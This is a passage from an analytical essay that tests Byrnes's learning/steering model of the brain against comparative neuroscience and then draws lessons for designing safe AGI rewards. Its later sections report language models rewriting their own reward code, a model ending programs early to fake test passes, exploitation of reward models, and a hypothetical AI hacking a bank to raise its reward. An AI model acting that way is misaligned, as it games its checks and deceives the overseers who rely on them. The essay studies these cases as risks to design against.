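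The team also compared the genes active in early-born neurons from chicks and mice. When they combined the data, four of the six groups of excitatory neurons came almost entirely from one species, while all four groups of inhibitory neurons contained cells from both. Mammals also produce the circuit differently. A single stem cell in the mouse cortex can give rise to all its types of excitatory neuron, but in the chick's nidopallium and arcopallium, at least two kinds of stem cell in different places must contribute.

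Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, compared cells from across the adult and developing chicken pallium with those of mice and reptiles. They too found that birds and mammals share most inhibitory types. Excitatory neurons in the hippocampal region matched well, but those elsewhere had diverged. Some mesopallial cells resembled neurons of the claustrum and the deep layers of the mammalian cortex, and some nidopallial cells resembled those of the piriform cortex.

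The 2024 preprint described the match between the mesopallium and deep cortical layers as a homology, but the published abstract reports only that their gene activity is similar. That caution is sensible because, according to Zaremba and colleagues' preprint, the matching mouse cells send fibres to the thalamus, whereas mesopallial cells mostly connect to other parts of the telencephalon. *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* compared the stretches of DNA that control genes in each cell type and likewise found that inhibitory cells are highly similar across species.

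Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude that the sensory circuits probably evolved separately, though they acknowledge that their methods can't rule out a shared ancestral circuit whose development later changed. Nobody has described such circuits in amphibians, and later work did not confirm an early proposal that bony fish have them, which makes separate evolution more likely.

### What separate evolution would mean

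If two groups of animals evolved the same circuit from different tissue, that would be evidence that the circuit is useful. It would also show that the circuit does not require six layers or the particular excitatory cells that mammals use. If the circuit is for learning, this would support the idea of a general learning design that evolution can reach by more than one path.

Evidence that a three-step sensory circuit evolved twice counts against the idea that every vertebrate inherited the same fully formed learning subsystem. But Byrnes claims less than that, because he thinks the ancestral learner was simpler than ours. An old pallium that already learned could have acquired the circuit twice. The conserved inhibitory cells, hippocampus and basal ganglia are consistent with such an ancestor.

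These comparisons still don't directly test Claim 1. Gene activity and birth dates can show which neurons are related, but not whether their circuit starts out empty. Finding that out requires experiments on what untaught animals can do, such as those on imprinting.

The hyperpallium and nidopallium come from different sectors of the embryo, but Zaremba found that many of their neurons, which start out distinct, become alike late in development and use nearly the same genes by adulthood. This matters for Byrnes's method because it makes an adult region's embryonic sector an unreliable guide to its properties, even within the pallium.

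### Fish that see and learn with other parts

In fish, the optic tectum does much of the visual processing that the cortex does in mammals. A zebrafish larva hunts small prey within days of hatching, using the tectum and a neighbouring region to find its target. Byrnes would place both in the Steering Subsystem.

The tectum can change with experience. Germán Sumbre and colleagues (2008) showed zebrafish larvae regularly spaced flashes. When the flashes stopped, some neurons in the tectum kept firing in the same rhythm for up to about twenty seconds. The fish briefly stored one interval, so this memory looks like a mutable variable.

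Fish seem to use the forebrain when they learn to hunt better. Claire Oldfield and colleagues (2020) found that larvae raised with live prey started more attacks than larvae fed on inert food. The visual areas of both groups mapped the prey's position similarly, but prey activated the telencephalon and the habenula, another forebrain region, more strongly in the experienced fish. Disrupting the habenula made the experienced fish worse at catching prey. Manuel Portavella and colleagues (2002) found that damage to one part of the goldfish pallium impaired learning about danger, while damage to another part impaired learning about places. Fish therefore seem to divide the work much as Byrnes expects, even though their tectum does more of it.

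Electric fish are a stronger challenge to Claim 2. An elephantnose fish produces brief electrical pulses and senses how nearby objects distort them. The pulses also stimulate its own sensors, which could hide weaker signals from outside.

In 1981 Curtis Bell blocked the pulse that electric fish emit but left the brain's command to produce it intact. He delivered an artificial electrical stimulus each time the command occurred, then stopped the stimulus after several minutes. The command alone now caused a response in the electrosensory lobe, part of the hindbrain, that was roughly the opposite of the response to the stimulus. The fish had learned to predict the stimulus and subtract it. Later experiments showed that synapses in the lobe itself change during this learning.

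This example meets the three tests for learning from scratch better than any other in the hindbrain outside the cerebellum. Many synapses can change separately, the lobe stores the result, and the prediction matches whatever stimulus the experimenter chooses. The inputs are less arbitrary than in eyeblink conditioning, because the lobe always learns what accompanies a small set of signals, including the fish's own commands.

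But the lobe has granule cells and parallel fibres like those of the cerebellum, so Byrnes's argument from wiring would put it in the Learning Subsystem. The lobe is therefore more a problem for the names "hindbrain" and "brainstem" than for the distinction between learning and steering. Mammals have a similar circuit in the dorsal cochlear nucleus, a hearing centre in the brainstem. Shobhit Singla and colleagues (2017) found that this circuit cancels responses to the sounds a mouse makes by licking. Claim 2 therefore needs an exception for cerebellum-like tissue in mammals as well.

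### Two odour pathways in the fly

In fruit flies, about fifty types of projection neuron, each carrying a different kind of odour signal, connect to both the mushroom body and the lateral horn. Byrnes says this is in "beautiful agreement" with his view that each subsystem needs its own sensory input.

The fruit fly's mushroom body has about 2,000 Kenyon cells on each side of the brain, and each typically combines signals from six or seven projection neurons. Sophie Caron and colleagues (2013) found no pattern in the inputs that individual Kenyon cells received. Dopamine neurons that signal reward and punishment adjust the connections from Kenyon cells to a few dozen output neurons, which bias the fly towards approach or avoidance. The lateral horn's wiring is more regular, because each type of projection neuron ends in roughly the same place in every fly.

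Steven de Belle and Martin Heisenberg (1994) raised flies on a chemical that prevented most of the mushroom body from forming. The adults could smell normally but could not learn to associate an odour with a shock. The innate response to odours and the ability to learn about them therefore depend on different structures, at least in this test.

Later work showed that the pathways meet again. Michael-John Dolan and colleagues (2018) identified lateral horn neurons that receive signals from a mushroom body output neuron. Flies needed these cells to recall that an odour had come before a shock, and also for their unlearned attraction to some odours. Training changed how the cells responded, but input from the mushroom body could account for the change. Byrnes expects this arrangement, in which learned predictions reach innate circuits.

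Innate influence on the mushroom body is harder for him to explain. Zhihao Zheng and colleagues (2022) traced connections in electron microscope images of a whole fly brain and found that signals for food odours converge on the same Kenyon cells more often than expected by chance. This wiring could be a helpful innate architecture, which Claim 1 permits.

Lasse Bräcker and colleagues (2013) found something closer to innate useful output from the mushroom body. Flies avoid carbon dioxide without training. When the researchers blocked the mushroom bodies, well-fed flies still avoided it, but hungry flies did not. Blocking a dedicated projection neuron that carries the carbon dioxide signal to the mushroom body had the same effect.

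The hungry flies might have learned something about carbon dioxide earlier, since it builds up in crowded vials. Researchers could test this with *rutabaga* mutants, which are poor at learning about odours. If hungry mutants raised in fresh air still needed their mushroom bodies to avoid the gas, the fly's learning centre would have a useful output that it had not learned.

In flies, inputs to the mushroom body are scattered, like those to the mouse's piriform cortex, while inputs to the lateral horn are ordered, like those to the mouse's cortical amygdala. Both of these mouse regions, however, belong to the pallium. The evidence from flies supports the idea that innate and learned responses to smell need separate pathways, but it doesn't show that the innate pathway avoids the cortex in mammals.

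### Is the mushroom body an ancient cortex?

Byrnes suggests that the cortex and mushroom body are homologous, which would mean that their last common ancestor, perhaps 700 million years ago, already had some learning system. Raju Tomer and colleagues (2010) found shared patterns of gene activity in the embryonic mouse pallium and the mushroom bodies of a marine worm, which supports a similar idea.

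A recent comparison makes a close match between fly and vertebrate brain cells less likely. In *Whole-genome duplication shaped cell-type evolution in the vertebrate brain*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared brain cells from humans, mice, lizards and lampreys with those of amphioxus, a small fish-like animal without a backbone. Amphioxus is much more closely related to vertebrates than flies are, but most of its neurons did not match any single family of vertebrate neurons. They conclude that most of these families arose in early vertebrates, after the vertebrate lineage split from that of amphioxus.

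Two regions can still be homologous if their cell types diverged later, and amphioxus might have lost features its ancestors had. But if the mushroom body and cortex evolved separately, that would count only against an ancient origin for Byrnes's division. It would also give him another example of evolution producing a learning system trained by an innate one.

Byrnes also considers the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. He cites Heon-ick Ha and colleagues (2010), who found separate sets of neurons for innate odour preferences and for learned changes to them. He thinks this fits two subsystems better than a single pretrained circuit, but says he doesn't know how far the learning pathway starts from scratch. Claim 4 doesn't apply to the worm, because its neurons have nearly the same identities and connections in every individual, so the genome can specify exactly which neuron to connect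 to a reaction.

### How much can brain size show?

To argue that flexible behaviour needs a large Learning Subsystem, Byrnes compares how much of the brain the telencephalon occupies in different animals.

| Animal | Telencephalon as a share of brain volume |
|---|---|
| Human | 87% |
| Chimpanzee | 79% |
| Certain parrots | 77% |
| Chicken | 51% |
| Crocodile | 45% |
| Frog | 22% |

The ranking roughly matches most people's impressions of these animals' intelligence. Parrots are the most informative case because their lineage enlarged the pallium separately from ours. However, the telencephalon is not the same as the Learning Subsystem. It includes the pallidum, which Byrnes has partly moved out of the Learning Subsystem, and excludes the cerebellum, which is part of it.

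Volume is also a poor measure of computing capacity, because neurons are packed more densely in some brains than in others. *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes*, which covers 251 species, reports that birds and mammals separately evolved larger brains and more neurons. Their brains are on average about six and eight times larger, respectively, than expected for a reptile of the same weight. Density generally falls as brains grow, so doubling a brain's volume doesn't double its neurons. Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues (2016) found that a macaw has more neurons in its pallium than a macaque does, although the macaque's brain weighs about four times as much.

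Byrnes's figures are therefore good evidence that animals with more flexible behaviour tend to devote more of their brains to the telencephalon. They can't show that the telencephalon learns from scratch, since a large region full of innate skills would also take up space. The small share of the frog's brain devoted to it doesn't prove that frogs learn little, since honeybees can learn colours, odours and routes with about a million neurons in total.

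## What must a rough brain model get right to guide the design of safe AGI?

An engineer can work with a false model if its errors don't change any decision. Treating the Earth as flat works for laying a patio, but not for planning a flight across an ocean. Byrnes's picture of the brain is too simple in places, and whether a particular error matters for safety depends on how correcting it would change the design of an AGI.

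Five features of the picture affect the design:

- whether learning can change the part that computes reward
- how innate signals attach to learned concepts
- whether the learner can act on the part that rewards it
- what influences come from outside both parts
- what the learner contains at the start

### Can learning change the reward?

In the model, programmers write a reward function, the code that turns events into rewards. The learner doesn't rewrite this code, so someone could read it before switching the machine on. In animals, though, experience can change the steering subsystem. Winning fights strengthens synapses in a mouse's hypothalamus, and a young owl's midbrain shifts its sound map place by place. How much this should worry a designer depends on how many quantities change.

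Suppose a household robot earns reward for charging its battery and loses 10 points if it pushes a person aside to reach the charger. The designer wants to be sure that pushing never increases the robot's total reward.

If charging always earns 5 points and pushing someone loses 10, pushing someone to reach the charger leaves the robot with 5 − 10 = −5, so this one calculation is enough to decide against pushing.

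Now suppose that the reward for charging starts at 0, rises by 1 after each failed attempt to charge, and stops at 20. This works like the count of fights won. The designer can try all 21 values and find that pushing gives a net gain whenever the reward is 11 or more. Lowering the limit from 20 to 9 makes the worst case a net reward of −1, which removes the fault.

Finally, suppose that a neural network with 10,000 learned weights sets the reward from a camera's view of the scene. Even if each weight had only two possible values, there would be 2^10,000 combinations, a number with more than 3,000 digits, so no computer could try them all.

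The designer could stop the network from learning before testing it, but there are also too many possible scenes to test them all. If 1,000 random scenes produce no failure, the designer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3 scenes in 1,000 would. In a robot that meets 10,000 scenes a day, the network might still favor pushing 30 times a day. The real figure could be higher, because a learner seeks out rewarding situations rather than meeting them at random. If the network starts learning again, it will change, and the test results will apply only to the earlier version.

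| What sets the reward for charging | Adjustable quantities | Settings to check |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number | 0 | 1 |
| One counter from 0 to 20 | 1 | 21 |
| A separate counter for each of 10,000 places | 10,000 | 210,000 |
| A network of 10,000 two-valued weights | 10,000 | More than 10^3,000 |

The number of adjustable quantities therefore matters more than whether there are any, but the third row shows that it also matters whether they interact. If the reward in each place depends only on that place's counter, the designer can quickly check the counters one at a time by computer. In the network, each weight can alter the effect of all the others, so there are far more combinations to check. The owl's map has many settings, but they may be more like the separate counters than the network's weights.

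Instead of checking the network, the designer could add a line of code that caps the charging reward at 9. Pushing someone would then never produce a net gain in reward, whatever the network had learned. But the cap covers only the harm that the designer foresaw, and it relies on a dependable detector for pushing people.

Byrnes's Claim 2, that the hypothalamus and brainstem contain little or no learning from scratch, can therefore be somewhat wrong without changing the design. If the reward code contains a few counters, a designer can limit their values and test them briefly. But if the lateral hypothalamus turned out to store what arbitrary cues mean, the brain would be an example of a learning system trained by another system that also learns. A designer who imitated it would have to treat the reward code as a trained model, keep earlier copies, and test it again after every change.

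### Can a reward point at a concept?

The designer of a machine knows which wire carries the signal from its pressure sensor. There is no sensor for kindness, and although the machine may learn a concept of it, the designer can't know beforehand which part of the network will represent that concept.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, compared this problem with the one the genome faces in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). If we want an AI to value trees, he notes, nobody can write code before training that reads from the AI's internal state how many trees it believes exist. Turner argues that, for similar reasons, the genome can't build a circuit that fires when a person thinks about death, cheating on a partner or someone of higher status. The genome could wire a detector for cute faces to the retina, because the retina's cells are in predictable places.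 Turner concludes that abstract values and biases grow out of fairly simple innate machinery, such as rewards and the settings of learning algorithms.

This question concerns what Claim 4 implies for engineers. Turner describes three possibilities: the genome may have found a way to reach learned concepts that engineers could copy, it may have found one that they can't copy, or it may not reach most of them at all. He favours the last. In that case, people come to care about their families although no innate circuit detects the thought of a family, and engineers might guide an AI by similarly indirect means.

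Turner considers whether learning might put a concept such as "person" in the same relative place in every brain. He replies that the cortex of someone blind from birth has a very different layout. A circuit wired to the usual place would fail in blind people, so it can't explain why they care about others. He first put the chance that the genome has access to several interesting mental events below 4%, raised it to 8% after a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, and later lowered it to 3%. He based these estimates on judgment, since nobody has measured anything of the kind.

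Turner's argument works best against circuits that look for a concept at a fixed location. One commenter proposed a different method, "proxy matching", in which a crude innate detector fires at roughly the right moments during a critical period and the learned circuit that best matches it gradually takes over. The commenter's main example is imprinting. A chick can become attached to a person who happens to be nearby at the right age, which is the kind of mistake a crude detector would make. Turner answered that imprinting starts from things the senses detect directly, so it doesn't show that the genome can access an abstract idea such as being cheated.

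Another commenter argued that evolution built circuits to regulate hunger, danger and mating long before there was a cortex. On this view, the cortex learns to predict the bodily states that these circuits control. The thought of an armed stranger can then trigger the old fear response, even though the genome never specified where in the cortex that thought would be. Turner agreed that his essay should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that this mechanism gives the genome access to abstract concepts. The mechanism is close to Byrnes's Thought Assessors, so part of the disagreement is over whether a learned link counts as access.

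Engineers also have an option that the genome lacks. They can wait until a network has learned, show it pictures with and without trees, and find the units that respond to trees. Turner's obstacle is therefore less severe for them. But Byrnes points out that a brain-like AGI would keep learning, so the units that represent trees this month might not do so next month.

### Miller's reply from heritability

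Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, replied to Turner in *The heritability of human values* (2022), criticizing shard theory. In that theory, Turner and Quintin Pope describe human values as learned, situation-dependent decision-making habits that develop from crude innate rewards. Miller considers this close to the blank-slate view.

He first objects that the genome never has to scan a finished brain. Genes that build a useful trait spread, and if this required a scan, evolution could not have produced a spine or a retina either.

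This misses Turner's point that development puts the retina in the same place every time but doesn't do this for a child's idea of death.

Miller's second argument uses heritability, the share of the variation in a trait within a population that genetic differences account for. He cites a 2015 analysis of twin studies that covered 17,804 traits and found an average heritability of 49%. He reports that political, religious and moral values are moderately heritable too, and that growing up in the same family has little effect on many of them. Heritability can also rise with age, as it does for intelligence, from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. Miller would expect heritability to fall with age if genes set up a few crude rewards before birth and upbringing did the rest.

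In the comments on *The heritability of human values*, Byrnes said he finds twin studies compelling and sees no conflict. He imagines a girl whose innate rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing, but who never hears such ideas at home. As an adult she meets more people and reads more, and eventually finds the ideas that suit her. Genetic influence on her politics would therefore grow with age, although her genome contains nothing about politics. Pope guessed that genes account for about half the variation in people's values, and said shard theory is about how they do so.

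Differences in reading ability are substantially heritable, even though the genome does not encode the alphabet. The heritability of a value is therefore poor evidence that an innate circuit detects the corresponding concept.

Byrnes also doubts that there is a separate gene for each of the thousands of things he likes, such as a certain brand of chocolate, the Charles River and his neighbour. He thinks programmers could describe the innate reward circuitry in perhaps thousands of lines of simplified code, whereas describing everything an adult wants might take millions or billions.

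By the end of the exchange, Turner and Miller were closer to agreement. Turner accepted that evolution has shaped people to avoid death in many ways, and denied only that there is a circuit that fires if and only if someone is thinking about death.

One of Miller's points still matters for design. He cites studies that find genetic influence on wiring throughout the cortex, not just in the areas below it. Byrnes replies that a person's genome makes particular areas more likely to learn particular patterns. If so, some inherited differences in values could come from differences in how people learn, not in their reward systems. An AGI with a copy of the human reward system but a different kind of learner might therefore develop different values.

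If Claim 4 is right, a designer has to build the link between reward and concept in stages and test how far it extends. Marblestone's essay in *Asterisk* mentions a 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman that builds such a link. The model starts with a detector for one thing setting another in motion, and labels the cause as a hand. It then uses a face detector to learn which way people are looking, on the assumption that eyes tend to look towards hands. The modellers never had to locate the concept of gaze, but gaze is a far simpler concept than kindness.

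If Claim 4 is wrong, the brain has some working method for connecting an innate signal to an abstract idea before it has learned that idea. Finding that method would become a priority for AGI designers, because it would be more useful to AI safety than almost anything else neuroscience could offer.

### Can the learner act on its own teacher?

The evidence shows that the learning part influences the steering part more than in a simple version of the model, where the steering part sends rewards and gets back only predictions. For example, a mouse learns to stop fleeing from a shadow with help from its higher visual cortex, and people who expect pain relief feel less pain.

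Programmers who believed the simple version might leave the reward code where the learner could reach it, instead of storing it where the learner can't write and recording every attempt to change it. Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) demonstrated this danger by training language models on a series of tasks that offered increasingly serious ways to cheat. A small fraction of the time, the models then rewrote the code that computed their own reward, without having been trained to do so.

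Locking an AI's reward code is not enough to make it safe. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes imagines an AI whose innate drive is to increase a bank balance. It works well at first, but a more capable version could borrow money or hack into the bank's website. Either would earn it reward in an unwanted way without changing the reward code. Similarly, people who take heroin change what reaches their reward system without changing the genes for it.

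It might be safe to give a machine access to its reward code if it already wanted what its programmers intended. Byrnes describes an argument, common in writing on shard theory, that such a machine would use the access to protect its existing goals. But a machine with the wrong goals would protect those just as carefully, so programmers would have to be sure of its motives before allowing access. Byrnes stresses that this would require extraordinary insight into its thoughts.

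### What comes in from outside both parts?

Hormones, infections and gut microbes all change what animals want. Byrnes expects these influences to be easy to imitate, since programmers can write virtual hormones. They can do this for any influence they know about, but a designer who assumes the two-part diagram is complete may not look for others.

Marblestone's essay reports Geoffrey Hinton's hope that mammals' maternal instinct, which lets a baby influence a much more capable mother, could be a model for AI. But in mice, pregnancy hormones prepare the parental circuit. An engineer who copied the circuit from a female that had never been pregnant and left out the hormones might be copying an animal that neglects pups.

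An AGI would have outside influences of its own, including its users, software updates and other AIs. Byrnes also warns that programmers choose a machine's code and its "childhood", but not the world where it keeps learning. If the human steering system produces decent adults only in certain surroundings, copying the system may not be enough. Designers would need to find out which surroundings matter and whether an AGI would ever be in them.

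### What does the learner contain at the start?

Claim 1 is that the Learning Subsystem starts out useless. A reader suggested to Byrnes that evolution might give a mostly learned circuit a few hardwired predictors. For example, the starting connections could make a newborn flinch at the right moment, and experience would then improve them. Byrnes doubted that any part of the human brain works like this. He added that if one did, his hypothesis would be wrong, but his main lessons for AGI would still hold.

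His reasons were that the circuit would still need a learning algorithm and supervisory signals, and that the genome still couldn't encode in advance what most neurons would come to represent. He also argued that a lifelong instinct would still need sensory circuits that don't learn, and that nearly all the information in the adult brain would still come from learning.

Most of these reasons hold up. A predictor that keeps learning may drift from its starting values, so it can't guarantee a lifelong reaction. An apparently innate response to fox odour passes through the cortical amygdala, which Byrnes classes as part of the learning subsystem, but this suggests only that the stable circuits may lie in unexpected places.

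The argument from the quantity of information is weaker. Byrnes himself holds that the Steering Subsystem is a small part of the brain but determines much of what a person wants, so a small innate contribution to the learner could also matter.

A hypothetical robot can either work alone or ask a person for help. It starts with built-in guesses that working alone is worth 1 and asking is worth 0, but working alone actually earns 0.5 and asking earns 0.8. The robot always picks the option with the higher guess, then moves that guess halfway towards the reward it received. Its guess for working alone falls to 0.75, then to 0.625, and gets ever closer to 0.5. Since this guess never falls below 0, the built-in guesses keep the robot from ever asking for help, although asking would have earned it more.

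The outcome changes if the robot sometimes tries asking at random. The first try raises its guess for asking to 0.4, and the second to 0.6. By then its guess for working alone is probably close to 0.5, so it begins to ask. Byrnes's lessons therefore still hold with hardwired predictors if the learner explores enough to correct them. If it doesn't, the designer has to examine the starting weights as carefully as the reward code.

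Engineers will face this question whatever neuroscientists find in the cortex, because an AGI need not start from random weights. A company might attach a reward system to a language model already trained on a vast amount of human writing. Such a learner would begin with concepts of money, power and deception, and its rewards would act on its existing habits.

### Where language models get their training signals

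Developers usually begin training a language model by having it predict the next fragment of a text and scoring each guess against the actual text. They then reward the model for good answers, often using another trained model to assign the rewards.

In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had about 40 contractors compare a language model's answers. They trained a second language model, with six billion weights, to predict the contractors' preferences, and used its score as the reward for training the first. The same year, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic replaced human judgments about harmful answers with those of a language model that followed a list of written principles.

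Fixed rules became more prominent in 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model with rules that checked, for instance, whether a mathematics answer was correct. Its researchers avoided a learned judge because they had found that models tended to exploit one during large-scale training. But no simple rule can recognise good advice, so they used learned judges for general requests when they trained the finished model, R1. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, had its Kimi K2 model grade its own open-ended answers against written criteria, and kept correcting the grader using tasks with checkable answers.

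| Source of the reward | What computes it | Nearest thing in Byrnes's model |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and answer checkers | Fixed code | An innate reward |
| Reward model | A network trained on people's preferences | A Thought Assessor |
| The model grading itself | The learner, or a copy of it | Nothing close |

The companies with the most capable models publish fewer details than these. Their 2026 models probably use a mixture of the same methods, in proportions that outsiders can't check.

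Thought Assessors learn to predict innate reactions much as reward models learn to predict human judgements. The innate reaction keeps correcting a Thought Assessor, whereas developers often freeze a reward model while the language model trains against it. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2022) studied the effect of training against a frozen reward model, using a large reward model in place of human judges and smaller ones trained to imitate it. As they optimised answers for a small model's score, the large model's score rose at first, then fell as the answers began to exploit the small model's mistakes.

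Fixed rules have loopholes too. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reported that a model in training learned to end a program early, so that the system recorded a pass without running all the tests. The reward code had this loophole even though it was short and readable.

Language models also weaken Turner's comparison with the genome. Training on text ties the concept of a tree to the word "tree", so a developer can ask a judging model whether an answer mentions trees without finding the neurons involved. The genome can't use words to pick out a concept in the cortex. But the judging model's concept of "honest" or "helpful" may differ from the developer's, and training can then produce answers that score well with the judge but aren't what the developer wanted.

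Marblestone concedes in *Asterisk* that Byrnes's picture has little bearing on AI safety if large language models turn out to be enough for AGI. He points out that their knowledge is fixed after training, while a brain keeps learning. Byrnes expects AGI to need a different, more brain-like design. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he writes that aligning AGI agents trained by reinforcement learning (learning from reward) is different from aligning today's language models, and much harder. He thinks language models get most of their abilities, and much of their good behaviour, from imitating human text.

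Marblestone's concession is right about the anatomy, since a developer can't learn how to train a language model from the amygdala. But the questions about who changes the reward and whether the learner can exploit it still apply, and they matter more as developers rely more on rewards for long tasks and less on imitation.

### How the picture could mislead

The two-part picture could lead people to think that an AGI has a small, separate reward module and that reading it would show them what the AGI wants. Suppose a company's reviewers find no fault in 3,000 lines of reward code and approve the system. If Byrnes's estimate for humans is any guide, a description of the system's learned goals might be a thousand times longer, and the reviewers would have read none of it.

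The brain gives little support for confidence that designers can inspect an AGI's reward separately from what it learns. Researchers have found no pathway that carries only the innate reward; dopamine neurons receive it already mixed with learned expectations. In Byrnes's own model, the steering circuits sometimes adopt the learning subsystem's evaluation of a thought unchanged. When a language model is trained, the line of code that computes the reward may call another network with billions of weights, so a reviewer who reads that line learns almost nothing about what is being rewarded.

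Byrnes doesn't make this mistake. He writes in *Two subsystems* that nobody knows how to code any innate drive that would definitely keep an AGI under control, however harmless the drive sounds. But someone who borrows his diagram without his warnings could make it. To guard against this, a designer could label each box in the diagram with who can change its contents and how, and test the whole machine as well as the reward code.

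### Why a designer might keep it

Much of the evidence against a clean division concerns what evolution happened to build. An engineer can impose a stricter division than the brain has, for example by keeping the reward code in memory that the learner can't alter. The changes in the mouse's hunger circuits are then examples of what to prevent, and don't show that a machine must change in the same way.

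The picture also raises the question of where a machine's goals will come from. Hawkins takes comfort in the idea that a neocortex has no goals, but Byrnes replies that nobody plans to build an AGI from a neocortex alone, and that someone will attach a source of goals. He sorts the drives they might choose into three groups. Some may be necessary for intelligence, such as curiosity early in training and perhaps a tendency to pay attention to human speech. Others are human drives that intelligence doesn't require, including sympathy and guilt. The rest are invented, such as a drive to design better solar cells or increase a bank balance.

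Byrnes expects companies to combine the necessary drives with invented ones, because invented drives are easy to write and work well while the machine is weak. Nobody yet knows how to write a drive for sympathy, and his example of high-functioning sociopaths suggests that intelligence doesn't produce it automatically. A designer who saw the brain as one undivided learner might expect kindness to appear as the machine became more capable.

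The rough model also suggests research directions. Marblestone proposes comparing the steering circuits of related species that have different social instincts. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes treats human social instincts as apparent proof that some reward functions produce agents that aren't ruthless, and asks what general principle makes such reward functions work.

That proof depends heavily on Claim 3, that all motivation comes ultimately from the Steering Subsystem. If part of human kindness comes from the cortex's structure, hormones that act directly on it, or a long childhood among other people, then humans show only that the rewards can work in combination with these other sources. A designer who copied the rewards alone could follow the research programme faithfully and still produce a ruthless machine. It would matter much less if a patch of auditory cortex turned out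 to prefer the rhythm of a pup's call before any learning.
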